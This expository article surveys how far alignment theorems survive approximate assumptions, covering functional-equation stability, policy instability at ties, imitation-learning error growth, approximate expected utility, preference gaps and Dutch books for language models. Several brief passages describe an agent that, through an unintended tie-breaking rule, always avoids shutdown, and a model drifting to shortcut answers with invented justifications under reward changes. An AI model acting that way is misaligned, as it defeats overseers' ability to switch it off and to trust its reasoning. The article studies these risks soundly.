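# Robustness of alignment theorems to approximately satisfied assumptions

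## What does it mean for a theorem's assumptions to hold only roughly?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend for them. Much of the work is experimental, but some of it consists of theorems, many from economics, decision theory and voting theory. By a standard theorem, an agent whose preferences obey a short list of consistency axioms chooses as though it were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values it gives to outcomes. Other theorems concern whether an AI will let people switch it off, whether it can learn what they want by watching them, and whether any voting rule can combine many people's rankings fairly.

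These theorems all have the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion holds". The assumptions are usually exact, for example that the agent's preferences are perfectly consistent, its behaviour is optimal, or its starting beliefs are correct. Real systems and real people don't meet such conditions. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, remarks that many results about individual and collective decisions rest on exact conditions that are false in many significant situations. If A is slightly false, we can't infer from "if A then B" whether B still holds, nearly holds, or fails completely. Finding out requires a second theorem with a weaker assumption.

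That looser premise is called an approximate assumption, meaning one that may fail by no more than a stated amount, written ε (epsilon). A theorem is stable if the error in its conclusion shrinks to zero as the violation of its assumptions does. It is knife-edge if arbitrarily small violations can make the conclusion fail by a large amount. An error bound is a formula that gives the largest error in the conclusion for each size of violation. A bound is vacuous if it is too loose to exclude anything, such as a bound of 3 on the error in a probability.

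Theorems about AI design also come in two kinds. A possibility result proves that some design with stated good properties exists, or that a particular design has them. An impossibility result proves that no system can meet every condition in a stated set. Robustness means something different for each kind, and possibility results are the easier place to start.

### The model case of stability

A function f is additive if f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. The only continuous additive functions on the real line are those that multiply by a fixed number. In 1940 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked, in a more general setting, whether a function that nearly satisfies such an equation must be close to one that satisfies it exactly. D. H. Hyers gave a partial answer the next year (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Hyers-Ulam-Rassias stability*). He showed that if f(x+y) is always within ε of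 f(x) + f(y), then exactly one additive function stays within ε of f everywhere, so the error in the conclusion is no larger than the error in the assumption.

The proof starts by setting y equal to x, which shows that f(2x) is within ε of 2f(x), so f(2x)/2 is within ε/2 of f(x). Applying the same step at 2x and dividing by 4 shows that f(4x)/4 is within ε/4 of f(2x)/2. Each further doubling adds half as much error as the one before, and ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … equals ε, so the numbers f(2ⁿx)/2ⁿ converge to a limit within ε of f(x). That limit is exactly additive because the original error of at most ε is divided by 2ⁿ, which shrinks it to zero as n grows.

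Rounding down is a good test of Hyers's theorem. It takes 2.7 and 2.6 to 2 each, which add up to 4, but it takes their sum, 5.3, to 5. It therefore misses additivity by 1, and never by more. Hyers's theorem then guarantees an additive function within 1 of it, and the doubling formula gives f(x) = x. Reem (2010), in *Remarks on the Cauchy functional equation and variations of it*, rounds an additive function whose graph is not a straight line, and the formula recovers that function too.

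Nascimento's own result has the same form and is closer to the concerns of alignment. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a decision-maker always respects the unanimous preferences of a group, its utility function over lotteries must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. In Nascimento's version, when every member rates x at least as high as y, the decision-maker may still prefer y, but by no more than ε. Its utility function then lies within ε/2 of some such sum.

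Occasionally the error vanishes, but this is too rare to rely on. For example, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, if a real-valued function f always keeps f(x+y) within ε of f(x)f(y), then either f is bounded or it satisfies f(x+y) = f(x)f(y) exactly.

### A chooser at a tie

Suppose an agent always picks the highest-scoring option, and its tie-breaking rule selects A when options A and B both score 10. If B's score rises by a millionth of a point, the agent picks B every time. The same happens if the increase is only a billionth of a point, so no error bound on the change in the agent's behavior can shrink to zero as the increase does.

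Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves the general version, with language models in mind. The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent moving between states, where each action sets the odds of the next state and the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it and then acting optimally. If the rewards change by at most ε, each action's value changes by at most ε/(1−γ), where γ is a number below 1 that sets how heavily later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, reward errors of 0.001 shift these values by at most 0.1. The optimal policy can still change abruptly, because wherever finitely many actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can make any one of them the only best action. Randomising evenly among m tied actions does not help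 much, because the agent then has to shift a total probability of (m−1)/m, at least a half, onto the new best action, however small the reward change.

The same bound implies that if the best action beats the runner-up by more than 2ε/(1−γ), no reward error of size ε can change the agent's choice, so the problem is confined to ties and near-ties. Xu also shows that entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its behaviour, restores stability, because a tiny bonus then changes the action probabilities only slightly. However, the agent will sometimes take the worse action on purpose.

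Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best achievable. An agent that switches from A to B because of a false millionth of a point has no regret by the original scores. In this situation, a tiny scoring error can overturn the conclusion "the agent picks A" but not "the agent's regret is small". Small regret is reassuring only if the scores capture everything that matters. In Xu's example, a model earns reward only for correct final answers, so sound reasoning and a shortcut with an invented justification score the same, and small changes elsewhere in the reward can move the model from one to the other. Similarly, if A is "allow the shutdown" and B is "prevent it", users care which action the agent takes, even if only a millionth of a point separates the scores.

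### The choice of yardstick

Even Hyers's theorem depends on how one measures the error. It allows the same error ε for all inputs. The theorem becomes false if the error is measured in proportion to the inputs, as engineers more often think of it. In that version, the error can be as large as ε times |x| + |y|, and some additive function must stay within a fixed multiple of |x| of the original function. *Stability Threshold for Multiadditive and Symmetric Mappings* (Dăianu, 2014) restates Z. Gajda's counterexample, a function that meets the proportional condition but has no additive function within any fixed multiple of |x|.

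With a fixed error, each step of the doubling argument contributes half as much as the last, so the sum converges. The argument fails for a proportional error because every step contributes the same amount. Dăianu also gives a bound for errors that grow like |x|^r + |y|^r with r other than 1: the distance to the nearest additive function is at most ε|x|^r times 2/|2−2^r|. That multiplier is about 3.4 at r = 0.5, about 15 at r = 0.9 and about 145 at r = 0.99, and there is no bound at r = 1. Gajda's function never exceeds ε/3 in size, so in absolute terms it is close to the zero function, which is additive. It is far from additive only in proportion to |x|, because its slope grows without limit close to zero.

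Units raise a similar problem. Multiplying a decision-maker's utility function by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but makes Nascimento's ε ten times larger, so a claim that an agent is "within 0.05" of rational is meaningless unless the scale is specified. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2026) fix the worst prize at 0 and the best at 1, because without a fixed normalisation the distance between two utility functions could be made arbitrarily large or small.

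### Worst case and average

Hyers's premise must hold for every pair x and y, so a single large exception violates it. Data about real systems rarely support a claim about every case. A tester can usually report only that a property held in, say, 99% of the cases tried.

There is a theorem for this situation too. It concerns functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, with strings added bit by bit without carrying. Such a function is additive if its output is 1 exactly when some fixed set of positions contains an odd number of 1s. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proposed testing for additivity by picking x and y at random and checking whether f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y). O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof that if the check fails for at most a share ε of pairs, then f agrees with some additive function on all but a share ε of inputs.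 The errors here can be large but must be rare, whereas Hyers's theorem allows errors everywhere if they are small. The correct value at any x can usually be recovered by picking a random y and computing f(y) + f(x+y). Each lookup uses a uniformly random input, so the answer is right with probability at least 1−2ε, even when f(x) is wrong.

But "a share ε of inputs" presupposes a distribution over inputs. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) deals with strings whose bits are 1 with some probability other than a half. If two independent strings each have 1s in about 10% of places, their sum has 1s in about 18%. The original test therefore queries f on strings unlike those of interest, so a correct test must draw its samples differently.

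An assumption that holds only on average is much less reliable when an agent is optimising, because the agent's own choices determine which inputs come up. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* studies a reward model, a learned stand-in for what people want, whose error is low on average over its data. Regret is guaranteed to be low if that error is low enough, but a model with low error that doesn't meet this threshold can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimisation carries the agent away from the situations the data covered.

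### Growth with outcomes and time steps

An error bound can be stable and still useless if it contains a factor that is large in practice. For approximate expected utility, Chambers and Echenique's bound is ε times one less than the number of possible prizes. On a scale from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.02, the bound is an excellent 0.02 for two prizes but reaches 1 for 51 prizes, which makes it vacuous.

A small violation does more damage when its effects build up over time. In imitation learning, a system learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. Suppose it errs with probability ε at each step, each step is worth one point, and it never recovers from an error. After an error at step t, the system loses every point from there to the end, so the expected loss over H steps is at most about εH²/2. With a 1% error rate, this bound is 50 out of 100 points on a 100-step task and 200 out of 200 on a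 200-step task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the H² growth, even when the expert is deterministic.

How errors grow also depends heavily on other assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that for discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, training on log-loss, the usual loss for predicting text, removes the penalty for length in some settings. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps disturbances on its own. In their construction, the learner cannot tell which of two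 systems it is in, and any smooth, simple policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. If errors grew by 10% a step, an initial error of 0.001 would be almost 14 after a hundred steps.

The discrepancy again comes partly from how error is measured. The milder bounds rely on the learner matching the expert exactly on most steps, which is possible with discrete actions, but with continuous actions the learner can only come close. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations, or more complex policies, can get around this problem. In the team's simulations, policies that committed to several actions at a time accumulated much less error than plain imitation did.

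### When an impossibility result is robust

Conditions that cannot all hold exactly can sometimes all hold approximately. For example, no number is both at most 0 and greater than 0, but 0 meets the first condition and is arbitrarily close to numbers that meet the second. A designer who needs the conditions to hold only approximately can ignore this impossibility. The same designer cannot ignore the fact that no number is both at most 0 and at least 1, because every number misses one of those conditions by at least a half.

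A robust impossibility result is of this latter sort. It shows that the conditions cannot all nearly hold, because in any system at least one must fail by a definite margin. Nascimento cites an example from voting theory, Elchanan Mossel's 2012 quantitative version of Arrow's impossibility theorem. If there are finitely many possible systems and each breaks some condition, one of them comes closest to meeting them all, so a positive margin always exists. The difficulty is in showing that this margin does not shrink to zero as the number of voters, outcomes or time steps grows.

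The contrapositive of any stable theorem is a robust impossibility result. Hyers's theorem, for example, implies that no function can satisfy the additive equation to within ε everywhere while straying more than ε from every additive function. For someone trying to build a safe system, stability is useful in a possibility result, because a slightly flawed system keeps most of the benefit. Stability in an impossibility result is bad news, because the builder might be able to design around a result that fails once its assumptions are slightly relaxed.

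## Does an agent that nearly obeys the axioms of rational choice nearly maximise expected utility?

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem that links consistent preferences to expected utility. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are options that give each of several prizes with a known probability, and it needs four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
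- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.

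An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign each prize a number such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of this, and also proves that the numbers are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

People often break independence. In a version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, they choose first between an 80% chance of 4,000 and a sure 3,000, then between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran the experiment, 80% of respondents took the sure 3,000 and 65% took the 20% chance of 4,000, so at least 45% made both choices. No utilities fit both choices. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first choice implies that the utility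 of 3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of 4,000, and the second implies that it is less.

Chambers and Echenique suggest that people who choose this way still come close to maximising expected utility. They model the choices with cumulative prospect theory, a rival theory in which people weight outcomes by distorted probabilities, using parameters from earlier estimates. In this model, raising the 25% chance to 27% makes the agent prefer it to the 20% chance of 4,000, which removes the contradiction. Raising it to about 25.3% would be enough.

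### A relaxed axiom and a nearby utility function

Four lotteries can't show that an agent nearly obeys an axiom, because an axiom covers every lottery. Chambers and Echenique therefore relax a general principle, the reduction of compound lotteries. If the best prize is 4,000 and the worst is nothing, we can describe any lottery by the chance of 4,000 that the agent finds equally good. In the fitted model, a sure 3,000 is as good as a 94% chance of 4,000. An agent that reduced compound lotteries exactly would find a 70% chance of 3,000 as good as a 66% chance of 4,000, because 0.7 × 0.94 is about 0.66. The fitted agent finds it only as good as a 58% chance. The relaxed axiom requires every such discrepancy to be smaller than ε, so this agent needs an ε of more than 0.07, well above the 0.02 that was enough to make the Allais choices consistent.

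The theorem's other assumptions must hold exactly. Preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, the best and worst lotteries are sure prizes, and a higher chance of the best prize (with the worst as the alternative) is always better. The theorem then gives two functions on lotteries, u and ℓ, both ranging from 0 to 1. The function u represents the agent's actual preferences, while ℓ is an expected utility. They agree on every sure prize, and on a lottery with k possible prizes they differ by less than (k−1)ε, which is 0.04 for three prizes and ε = 0.02. Given u, there is only one such ℓ.

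Conversely, if u and ℓ differ by less than ε everywhere, the agent satisfies the reduction axiom with an error of at most 4ε. So an agent that breaks the axiom badly can't be close to expected utility in this sense.

The proof defines u(p) so that the agent finds a u(p) chance of the best prize as good as lottery p. The relaxed axiom then implies that u of a gamble between two lotteries is within ε of the weighted average of their u values. The proof also defines ℓ(p) as the average of the prizes' u values, weighted by their probabilities in p. It compares u with ℓ by splitting prizes off the lottery one at a time. Each of the k−1 splits needed for a lottery with k prizes adds an error of less than ε. For the converse, replacing u with ℓ adds an error of up to 2ε for the component lotteries and up to 2ε more for the gamble between them.

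This bound is the one that became vacuous at 51 prizes with ε = 0.02, but that comes from the order of the splits and is not a fact about the agent. Suppose we instead divide the 51 prizes into two groups of nearly equal size, divide each group again, and continue. Six rounds are enough. The errors within a round combine as a weighted average, so each round costs less than ε and the total stays below 0.12. Dilworth, Howard and Roberts (2018), in *Extremal Approximately Convex Functions and the Best Constants*, found the best possible constant for functions that are convex to within ε. Their result applies here because u−ℓ and its negative are both functions of that kind. With ε = 0.02, the two bounds compare as follows:

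| Possible prizes | Chambers and Echenique | Using Dilworth and colleagues' constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.033 |
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.071 |
| 51 | 1.00 (vacuous) | 0.115 |
| 1,000,000 | vacuous | 0.40 |

The improved bound grows with the logarithm of the number of prizes. For a given lottery, the error is at most ε(1 + H), where H is the lottery's entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. The bound is therefore smaller for lotteries that concentrate their probability on a few prizes. Long tasks remain a problem. If each step has two possible outcomes and every complete history counts as a separate prize, fifty steps produce 2⁵⁰ prizes, and the improved bound is back at 1.

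Chambers and Echenique also relax independence directly. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, and we mix each with a third lottery, it must be possible to restore indifference by changing one of the mixing weights by less than ε. The resulting bound is ε times the square of the number of prizes. At ε = 0.02, the bound is 0.18 for three prizes and vacuous for eight or more. It is an open question whether this version has a converse.

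### The cost of using the nearby function

Suppose u describes what the agent wants, but an adviser chooses for the agent by maximising ℓ, which never differs from u by more than δ. The adviser may overrate the chosen option by up to δ and underrate the best one by up to δ, so the agent loses at most 2δ. For three prizes and ε = 0.02, Chambers and Echenique's bound puts the loss below 0.08, which is worth no more to the agent than an 8-percentage-point chance of the best prize. The agent agrees with ℓ's ranking of two options if their ℓ values differ by more than 2δ, but may disagree if the difference is smaller.

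The Allais choices fall below it. In the fitted model, ℓ gives the 25% chance of 3,000 a value of 0.234 and the 20% chance of 4,000 a value of 0.200, so the adviser picks the first. The agent's own u gives them 0.198 and 0.200, so the agent prefers the second. Following the adviser lowers the agent's utility by 0.002, equivalent to losing about a fifth of a percentage point in the chance of winning 4,000. This agent is almost indifferent in the choice that refutes expected utility as an exact theory, so, as with the tied options earlier, the adviser chooses differently from the agent but the regret is tiny.

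### Unknown probabilities and delayed rewards

In most decisions, the probabilities are unknown. For these, Chambers and Echenique use a version of a model by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, in which an option pays some amount of money in each possible state of the world. An expected utility maximiser in this model values an option at the average of its payments, weighted by the maximiser's own probabilities. If an agent's valuations never violate independence by more than ε units of money when two options are averaged, they are within 2ε of some such maximiser's valuations.

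Maxmin expected utility, a popular model of caution, does not meet this condition. A maxmin agent has a set of probabilities and values each option by its lowest expected payment across that set. Suppose the set includes every probability of rain from 40% to 60%. A bet that pays 100 if it rains is then worth 40, as is a bet that pays 100 if it stays dry. Half of each bet together pays 50 whatever the weather, so the combination is worth 50, while independence requires it to be worth 40. With stakes of 1,000, the gap is 100 instead of 10. Because the gap grows in proportion to the stakes, no expected utility function stays within a fixed distance of the agent's valuations.

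How serious this is depends on how the error is measured. The agent's valuation of a bet always differs from that of an expected utility maximiser who puts the chance of rain at 50% by at most a tenth of the difference between the two payments. If no bet can pay more than 100, the valuations never differ by more than 10. The approximation fails only if the stakes are unlimited and the permitted error is a fixed sum.

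A relaxed axiom gives an exact result in two cases. In one, the agent's rankings stay the same when every payment is multiplied by the same number. If such an agent's violations of independence stay bounded, it must maximise expected utility exactly, because any discrepancy would grow with the stakes and eventually exceed the bound. Maxmin agents have this scaling property but do not maximise expected utility, so their violations cannot stay bounded.

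The other case concerns delay. Let d(t) be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps after a delay t, and suppose d falls steadily towards zero. In the standard model, d shrinks by the same proportion in each period. Chambers and Echenique's relaxed axiom in effect bounds the difference between 1/d(t+s) and 1/d(t) times 1/d(s). Since 1/d grows without limit, the result on multiplicative functions from the previous section applies, and the standard model must hold exactly. The relaxed axiom therefore excludes hyperbolic discounting, a common description of human impatience, however large the tolerance. For example, if d(t) is 1/(1+t), the difference is t times s, which exceeds any bound when the delays are long enough.

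### The distance measured from choices

No experiment can check ε on every lottery. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) instead starts from a finite list of choices and measures how much the theory must be altered to fit them. It uses three large experiments in which each subject made 25 choices about how to divide a budget between two accounts. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, and a fair draw decided which account paid out.

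Their measure allows the subject's beliefs to vary from choice to choice, as long as the odds they imply never differ between choices by more than a factor of 1+e. The subject's distance from expected utility is the smallest e that makes all the choices consistent with a single risk-averse utility function. They proved that the distance is the same if the prices or the utilities, instead of the beliefs, are allowed to vary by that factor.

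Only five subjects made choices that fitted expected utility exactly. Among the other 3,719, the median distances in the three experiments were 2.73, 2.53 and 2.09. At a distance of 2.73, expected utility fits only if the subject acts, in at least one choice, as though an account with a 50% chance of paying had a chance of about 79% or 21%. Distances this large are hard to reconcile with the impression from the Allais choices that a change of 0.02 is enough.

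These numbers warrant some caution. The measure depends on a subject's worst choice, although Echenique and colleagues found that dropping one or two choices left their main correlations intact. It also depends on the budgets offered. In one experiment, 172 of 1,119 subjects had the same distance, 3.59, which came from the budget with the most lopsided prices. When the team tested whether misperceived prices could explain the choices, they rejected expected utility for at most 30%, 11% and 21% of subjects in the three experiments, and the shares depended heavily on how much misperception they allowed.

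Subjects whose choices fitted some utility function perfectly varied as much in their distance from expected utility as the whole sample did. Fitting a utility function is therefore little evidence of being close to expected utility, even though Chambers and Echenique's theorem assumes that choices fit one.

### The assumptions that stay exact

Transitivity is the easiest of these axioms to relax. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) studies a measure of how much money a trader could extract from a consumer whose purchases imply circular preferences. In its worked example, a consumer spends 11 on one bundle of goods and later, at different prices, 9 on another. The second bundle would have cost 3 less at the time of the first purchase, and the first bundle would have cost 2 less at the time of the second. A trader could exploit this to gain 5 on total spending of 20.

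If an agent has a price for every swap and would demand the same price to reverse it, then preferences that are only slightly circular are close to consistent ones. Each option can be scored by what the agent would pay to swap a fixed reference option for it. If no round trip through three options earns a trader more than ε, the price of any swap is within ε of the difference between the two options' scores.

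The continuity axiom rules out absolute priorities. Consider an agent that first minimises the chance of a catastrophe and looks at profit only to break ties. It won't accept any increase in that chance for any profit, so no finite weight on catastrophe reproduces all its choices. But if profits are limited and all probabilities are multiples of one in a million, a large enough finite weight does. For a given weight, the violation matters only when the options' chances of catastrophe differ so little that the weighted difference doesn't exceed the difference in expected profit.

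Completeness is more contentious. Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms (quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, 2026). Someone with two very different job offers may have no preference between them, even after one employer adds 100 dollars to the salary. Someone who was indifferent between the original offers would prefer the improved one. Philosophers call this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap. A single utility function cannot represent such gaps, but a family of them can if the agent prefers X to Y when every function in the family ranks X higher.

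### Can a capable agent have gaps?

Many writers on AI risk have argued that capable agents will have no such gaps. They say that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off by its own standards than another available strategy. Capable agents would avoid such losses, they argue, and so would end up maximising expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve losses. The theorems that do either concern only beliefs, as the theorems about sure-loss bets do, or assume that preferences are complete.

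The usual argument for completeness uses a sequence of trades. An agent holds A and has a gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with. But Thornley points out that its preferences never require it to make both swaps. It can follow the rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up A it refuses A−. The rule never requires it to act against a preference, because it has none between B and A−.

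Some critics answered that the theorems do exist but assume completeness. This dispute is mostly about words, since both sides agree that the theorems do not establish completeness. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell raise the more substantial objection that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to remove them. They imagine two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. One therefore vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, the other vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, and the pair can get stuck with mushroom.

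A random contract makes both of them better off. Suppose they would get 40 chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and 20 chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni. If they agree to accept half of the first kind and all of the second, they end up with 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number of anchovy pizzas. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents will tend to commit themselves to complete preferences whenever they prefer one option to another and have gaps between each of those and a third.

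They also list weaknesses in the argument. Their agent ignores the future when it trades but plans ahead when it signs the contract, and the two parties must agree on which offers are likely. They suggest the first assumption could still be realistic if a designer or training process sets a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance.

An agent that plans ahead can get the benefit without the contract. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule under which the agent considers whole plans and, among those it finds acceptable now, picks one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. The article proves that an agent applying this rule by reasoning backwards from the end of its decision tree avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty. It also examines whether the agent would gradually come to act as though its preferences were complete. For agents that do not foresee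 their future options, it proves that no preference gaps close unless new options appear, and that the number of mutually incomparable options limits how many can close after that. These results show that a capable agent can keep its preference gaps, but not that training would produce such an agent.

### Is a gap a small violation?

Suppose someone prefers a job to a 50% chance of the best prize, prefers a 70% chance of that prize to the job, and has no preference when the chance is in between. This gap in their preferences has a width of 0.2. If any two utility functions in an agent's family differ by at most w on the scale from 0 to 1, choosing by one of them loses at most 2w of expected utility as measured by any other. Narrow gaps are therefore a small violation in the same sense as a small ε. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes measures of how incomplete a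 person's preferences are, including separate measures for beliefs and tastes.

In practice, gaps in preferences are easy to mistake for errors. An experimenter who insists on an exact answer might hear that the job is as good as a 52% chance one day and a 68% chance the next. If the experimenter treated both answers as indifference, they would infer an ε of up to 0.16, even if the person had made no mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same problem for the human judgments that developers use to align AI systems. People must pick one of two answers even when they find them incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look less than rational.

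The gaps that matter most for AI safety are wide. Thornley wants to use them to build agents that do not resist shutdown. For this to work, the agent must have no preference about when it shuts down, even if one option becomes much more attractive in other ways. Its family of utility functions includes some that strongly favour an early shutdown and some that strongly favour a late one, so w is close to 1 and the bound of 2w is vacuous.

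This agent is very close to an expected utility maximiser in design, since it lacks only a rule for breaking ties, but not in behaviour. One tie-breaking rule would make it always avoid shutdown, and another would make it always seek shutdown. This is a practical danger because a training process that rewards decisive choices could supply a rule that nobody intended.

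## How much can slightly inconsistent beliefs cost an agent, and how inconsistent are language models?

An agent needs probabilities as well as utilities to maximise expected utility, and the usual argument that its probabilities must be consistent is about betting. Suppose an agent has a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. The agent considers 0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and 0.50 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker who sells the agent one of each collects 1.10 and pays out 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whatever the weather. If the credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from the agent instead. A set of bets that the agent considers individually fair, but that together guarantee it a loss, is called a Dutch book.

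Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that only inconsistent agents face this danger. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) gives the theorem in this form: an agent's credences in a finite set of events allow no Dutch book if and only if they all come from a single probability distribution. Such credences are called coherent. The theorem assumes that the agent will take either side of any bet at its stated prices, whatever the stake. With unlimited stakes, even a tiny inconsistency is ruinous: an agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5001 loses 0.0001 on one ticket of each kind, but 100 on a million of each.

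### The largest sure loss is a distance

A stable version of the theorem therefore needs a limit on stakes. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) caps the total stake at 1. In the rain example, the bookmaker can then sell only half a ticket of each kind, and the agent's loss falls to 0.05. The nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, are also each 0.05 away from the agent's. In general, with total stakes of 1, the largest sure loss equals the smallest ε for which some coherent credences lie within ε of the agent's on every event.

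Half of the proof is easy. Suppose some coherent credences lie within ε of the agent's. Under those credences, the agent misprices each ticket by at most ε, so bets with a total stake of 1 have an expected gain of at most ε. A sure gain can't exceed the expected gain, so it is also at most ε.

The other half uses the minimax theorem from game theory. In this game, the bookmaker picks bets to maximize the expected gain, and an opponent picks probabilities for the possible outcomes to minimize it. By the theorem, the expected gain under best play is the same whoever moves first. If the bookmaker moves first, the opponent's best reply is to make the bookmaker's worst outcome certain, so the expected gain is the largest sure gain. If the opponent moves first, the bookmaker puts the whole stake on the most mispriced event, so the expected gain is the distance to coherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*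 (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives this proof in a few lines and credits the result to earlier work.

The distance depends on how the stakes are limited. If each stake can be up to 1, the agent in the example loses 0.10, the sum of the two errors. If the squares of the stakes can add up to at most 1, it loses about 0.07, the straight-line distance. These differences grow with the number of events. An agent with fifty unrelated pairs of credences that each add up to 1.02 loses 0.01 if the total stake is 1, but 1 if each stake can be 1.

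*Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (Nascimento, 2023) proves the version with separate limits. If no bettor with stakes of at most 1 per event can be certain of gaining more than ε, then the agent's prices are the expected payments under some probability distribution, apart from errors that add up to at most ε. The same theorem applies to a group that combines its members' opinions. Suppose one expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, another gives them 1/3, 2/3 and 0, and the group settles on 1/3 each. No weighted average of the experts' probabilities is closer to the group's than 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the group's errors relative to that average add up to 2/3. A bet that pays 1 on the third outcome and loses 1 otherwise is worth 2/3 more to the group than to either expert.

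*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) uses a market maker whose prices move as the bettor trades. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation then loses about 0.01. With credences of 0.5 and 0.51 it loses only about 0.0001, so making the inconsistency ten times smaller makes the loss about a hundred times smaller. The same size of inconsistency also leads to a larger loss when credences are near 0 or 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum 0.1 away from 1, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but the loss is nearly six times as large.

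An agent whose credences lie within ε of coherence can also protect itself without correcting them, by demanding a margin of ε on every bet. In the rain example, with a margin of 0.05, it would pay at most 0.55 and 0.45 for the two tickets, so nobody could make a sure profit by selling it both for a total of 1. Dragonevskiy restates the statistician Peter Walley's general theorem that buying and selling prices avoid a sure loss if and only if some coherent credences fit between them.

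### Inconsistency over time

An agent can be coherent at every moment and still lose money through the way it changes its mind. Its credence today should equal the average of the credences it expects to have after seeing the next piece of evidence. Suppose its credence in a claim is 0.6 today but, by its own probabilities for tomorrow's evidence, will average 0.5 tomorrow. A bookmaker can exploit this with three trades:

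1. Today, sell the agent a ticket on the claim for 0.6.
2. Also today, pay the agent 0.5 for a promise to hand over tomorrow an amount equal to its new credence.
3. Tomorrow, buy the ticket back at the new credence.

The agent owes on the promise exactly what it receives for the ticket, so it ends up 0.1 poorer whatever the evidence was.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of an agent's wealth such trades can extract. Let D be the total variation distance between today's predictions and the average of tomorrow's, meaning the largest difference between their probabilities for any event. A bookmaker can be sure of taking at most D/(1+D) of the agent's wealth. The denominator is 1+D because the agent must be able to pay whatever it might owe. For example, suppose D is 0.1, the agent starts with 1, and the trades are scaled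 by α. The agent has 1−0.1α left after today's trades and might owe up to α tomorrow, so α can't exceed 1/1.1. The sure loss is then at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9% of its wealth.

This result is stable, because the loss is almost proportional to D when D is small, and even the maximum D of 1 costs the agent only half its wealth. But a bookmaker who can repeat the trades can take much more. When D is 0.01, the agent loses about 1% of its remaining wealth each round, and so about half its wealth over seventy rounds.

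Inconsistent updating can also hurt an agent that never places bets. Reason and colleagues studied models that choose which data to collect next, using formulas for an observation's value that agree whenever the model is coherent. For eight approximate models, two such formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions. In a simpler test, a regression model that ignored correlations between its uncertain parameters chose worse data than random selection when it used one formula, but nearly matched an exact model when it used the other. The size of the inconsistency indicated how much the formulas disagreed, but not how much harm a disagreement did, which depended on how accurate the model was.

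### Coherent beliefs can be wrong

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. No Dutch book exists against this forecaster, but the forecaster will still lose a lot of money. Andrews also points out that an agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility and still have a terrible utility function and terrible beliefs. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that larger language models largely satisfied the axioms but sometimes had unappealing goals.

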